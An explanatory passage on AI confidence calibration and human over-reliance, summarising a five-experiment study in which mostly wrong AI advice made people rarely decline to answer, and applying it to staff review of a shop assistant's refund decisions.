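Instructions about tone can change the confidence score as well as the wording. Telling a model to answer as an expert had the same effect in Xu and colleagues' tests. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in the prompt raised reported confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal confidence.

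Developers also publish rules for how their assistants should express themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version, including "Express uncertainty", which was a guideline, and "Do not lie", which was a user-level rule. A guideline like "Express uncertainty" can encourage a model to write about its doubts, but it can't make the model's wording reflect a correction that outside software applies afterwards.

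### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

When the guard's score is too low, the shop hands the case to a member of staff, who may also see what the assistant decided. Seeing the decision could make the review less independent. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants rarely declined to answer when they had access to AI advice, even though it was usually wrong.

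Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions because Step 3.5 Flash, the model that supplied the advice, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could ask for the advice in the first four experiments, while in the last one (Study 4) it appeared automatically. In some conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

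| | Declined: no AI | Declined: with AI | Right: no AI | Right: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| Study 1b (replication) | 44% | 3% | | |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

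People with access to the advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, as well as supplying answers to questions they would otherwise have skipped. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, participants' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

People were more careful when money was at stake, asking for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, but they were not careful enough to avoid losses. In Study 3, people with AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. They would have lost nothing by declining every question.

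These results don't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered the same questions correctly, but all the ones tested failed the hardest question. Following advice is sensible when the adviser is usually right, and the experiments don't show whether people would decline as rarely with a reliable adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues did not display a confidence score, and, as an IBM Think article notes, the study provides no evidence on whether uncertainty labels, source links or required human review would help.

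The shop's risk is that staff approve whatever the assistant proposed. Suppose the guard holds back refunds when the assistant's approval has a 60% chance of being right. Issuing them all automatically would cost an average of $16 per refund, since 40% of them would lose $40 each. A review that catches every undeserved refund costs $4, so it saves $12. If staff approve half of the undeserved refunds because the assistant recommended them, these errors add an average of $8 to the cost of each review, and the saving falls to $4.

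The shop could ask staff to make their own decision before they see the assistant's. It could test whether this helps by hiding the assistant's decision in a random half of the reviews and having a second person check the results. It could use the same kind of test to find out whether displaying the corrected score makes staff more likely to catch the assistant's mistakes.
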